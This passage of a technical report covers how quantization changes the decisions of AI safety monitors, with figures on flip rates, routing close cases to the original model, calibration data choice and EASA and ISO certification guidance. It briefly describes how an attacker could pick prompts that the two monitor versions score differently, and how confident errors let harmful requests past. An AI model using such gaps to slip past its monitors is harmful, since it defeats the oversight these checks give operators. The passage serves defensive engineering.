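| Small digits benchmark | 4 | 0.94% | 8 | 0.22% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3 | 3.47% | 4 | 1.20% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3 | 6.77% | 5 | 1.70% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 6 | 3.67% | 8 | 0.83% |

The boundary rule reduced flips by choosing more bits. A developer could also get more bits by setting a stricter limit on flips, and Kiselev does not compare the two. The rule's extra measurements would be most useful where the test set is too small to contain many flips. On the three smaller benchmarks, the boundary's relative movement on calibration data correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the flip rate on new data.

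The rule can also leave the developer with no acceptable format. When Kiselev quantized the activations as well as the weights, no bit width from 3 to 8 met the limits on CIFAR-10, with or without quantization-aware training. Quantization-aware training at 4 bits kept accuracy high enough to pass the accuracy rule but changed 16.7% of the original network's decisions. A developer who retrains a monitor this way should treat it as a new monitor.

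Kiselev also tried to account for the boundary in the rounding itself, by penalising changes in the smallest gaps. At 4 bits, this barely reduced how often the top two classes swapped places in close cases, from 36.0% to 35.6%. At 3 bits, it made such swaps more common.

A simpler measurement from the same study is the flip rate among the 20% of inputs with the smallest original margins. In a larger CIFAR-10 test, 6-bit weights reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points but changed 5.3% of all decisions and 24.5% of those in the low-margin group. About nine-tenths of the flips were therefore in that group.

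### Sending close cases to the original model

Since most flips occur at small margins, an operator can run the quantized monitor on everything and send only the small-margin cases to the full-precision version. Earlier experiments with reruns measured how many flips this catches, and Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, measured how much lost accuracy it recovers. They tested two image classifiers and one text classifier with 4-bit weights, on tasks where quantization had lowered accuracy by at least half a point.

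| Share sent to the original | Lost accuracy recovered | Computing cost, compared with the original alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62–76% | 32% |
| 25% | 85–93% | 47% |
| 50% | 97–99% | 72% |

The compute times assume that the quantized model is 4.5 times faster than the original. Running it on every input then takes 22% as much time as running the original, and sending a quarter of the inputs on to the original adds 25%. The operator must keep both models available, so a phone with too little memory for the original would have to send close cases to a server.

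Zhou and colleagues also describe a way to choose the cut-off with a statistical guarantee. For a monitor with one score and one threshold, the operator runs the original and quantized versions on 999 unlabelled inputs, records how much each score changes, and takes the tenth largest change. If that is 0.4, the operator accepts a quantized verdict only when its score is more than 0.4 from the threshold. Quantization can flip an accepted verdict only if it changes the score by more than 0.4, and a new input from the same source has at most a 1% chance of such a change.

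With one of the image classifiers, this method accepted 67.7% of inputs at the 1% level, and 0.10% of the accepted answers differed from the original's. At the 10% level, it accepted 85.2%, and 1.47% of those differed.

The method helps little when most margins are small. In text search, where a model picks the best match from thousands of documents, the method accepted only 11% of queries even at the 10% level. The guarantee also depends on new inputs resembling the calibration data. An attacker who searches for prompts that the two versions score very differently breaks that assumption.

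Margin rules don't catch confident mistakes. If the original and quantized monitors both give a harmful request a score of 0.02 against a threshold of 0.5, the quantized monitor allows it without passing it to the original, which would have allowed it too. Quantization can also occasionally cause confident errors, as it did in Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests. To find such errors, an operator needs people to label some of the confident verdicts as well as the close ones.

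### Choosing the sample data for quantization

Developers often take the sample text for GPTQ from Wikipedia or the web. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, replaced most of it with questions that the original model found difficult to decide. They gave each question a doubt score,

doubt = 1 − (probability of the first choice − probability of the second)

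so a question with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 scores 0.98. Their best recipe for close decisions used 128 samples, three-quarters of them high-doubt questions and the rest ordinary samples.

The test used SQuAD2, where a model must decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. This task resembles a monitor's decision to allow or refuse. The figures are averages over eight models at 4 bits.

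| Sample data | Same decision as the original | Average change in the share of questions judged answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 74.5% | 22.7 points |
| Random questions and answers | 82.7% | 13.5 points |
| 75% high-doubt, 25% ordinary | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| 100% high-doubt | 80.8% | 16.6 points |

Random questions, which are easy to obtain, accounted for more than three-quarters of the improvement in agreement, and choosing doubtful questions added only 2.3 points. For a guard model, the comparable first step would be to replace web text with prompts in the format the guard normally receives. Yang and colleagues did not test a safety classifier, and even their best recipe changed 15% of decisions, which would be far too many for most monitors.

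On six other question-answering benchmarks, the best recipe for SQuAD2 agreed with the original 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for random questions from the task and 86.4% for NF4, which needs no sample data. Questions that the original confidently gets wrong are a poor substitute for doubtful ones because their margins are large. Using them preserved fewer of the close decisions on SQuAD2.

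Adjusting the probabilities after quantization does not restore the original decisions. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number, so it cannot undo a flip between options. More flexible adjustments can undo flips, but one that raised accuracy on the six benchmarks from 68.3% to 70.3% also reduced agreement with the original from 82.5% to 77.7%. An operator therefore has to decide whether the converted monitor should match the original or be as accurate as possible.

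### What certification bodies require

Aviation has the most detailed published guidance on conversion. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets it out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper gives developers a list of objectives, several of which closely match the test procedure above:

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document changes made after training, such as quantization, and assess their effect |
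| IMP-01 | Set tolerances for the difference between the outputs of the trained and converted models |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion step and the tools it needs, and validate its effect |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion has not harmed the properties the model must keep |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training platform and the one used for verification |
| IMP-08 to IMP-10 | Test the converted model's performance, stability and robustness |
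| IMP-11 | Test it on the target hardware, then with the sensors and systems around it |

EASA leaves the size of the tolerances to the developer. For IMP-06, it expects developers to need specific verification methods, such as formal proofs. A developer can skip IMP-07 by verifying all the model's properties on the target platform. If an approved model later moves to a new platform, all the implementation objectives (IMP-01 to IMP-11) apply again, but the developer does not have to repeat the training work.

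The paper lists fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd convolution among the optimisations that developers may make at this stage, as long as the model's behaviour stays within the tolerances. Winograd convolution caused many of the false guarantees that Jia and Rinard found, so a developer who relies on a proof should check that the proof covers the convolution method in use. EASA also states that graphics processors will need separate guidance, partly because their order of execution can vary.

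These objectives are non-binding guidance. EASA has since released a proposed Issue 03 for consultation. Separately, it has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and still describes them as a proposal on its page. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

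The joint aviation standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is also unfinished. The committee's August 2025 slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the working group responsible, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

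ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults in a vehicle's AI. A faulty conversion could count as a systematic error, but ISO's public summary does not mention quantization or conversion. ISO lists the document's status as "to be revised".
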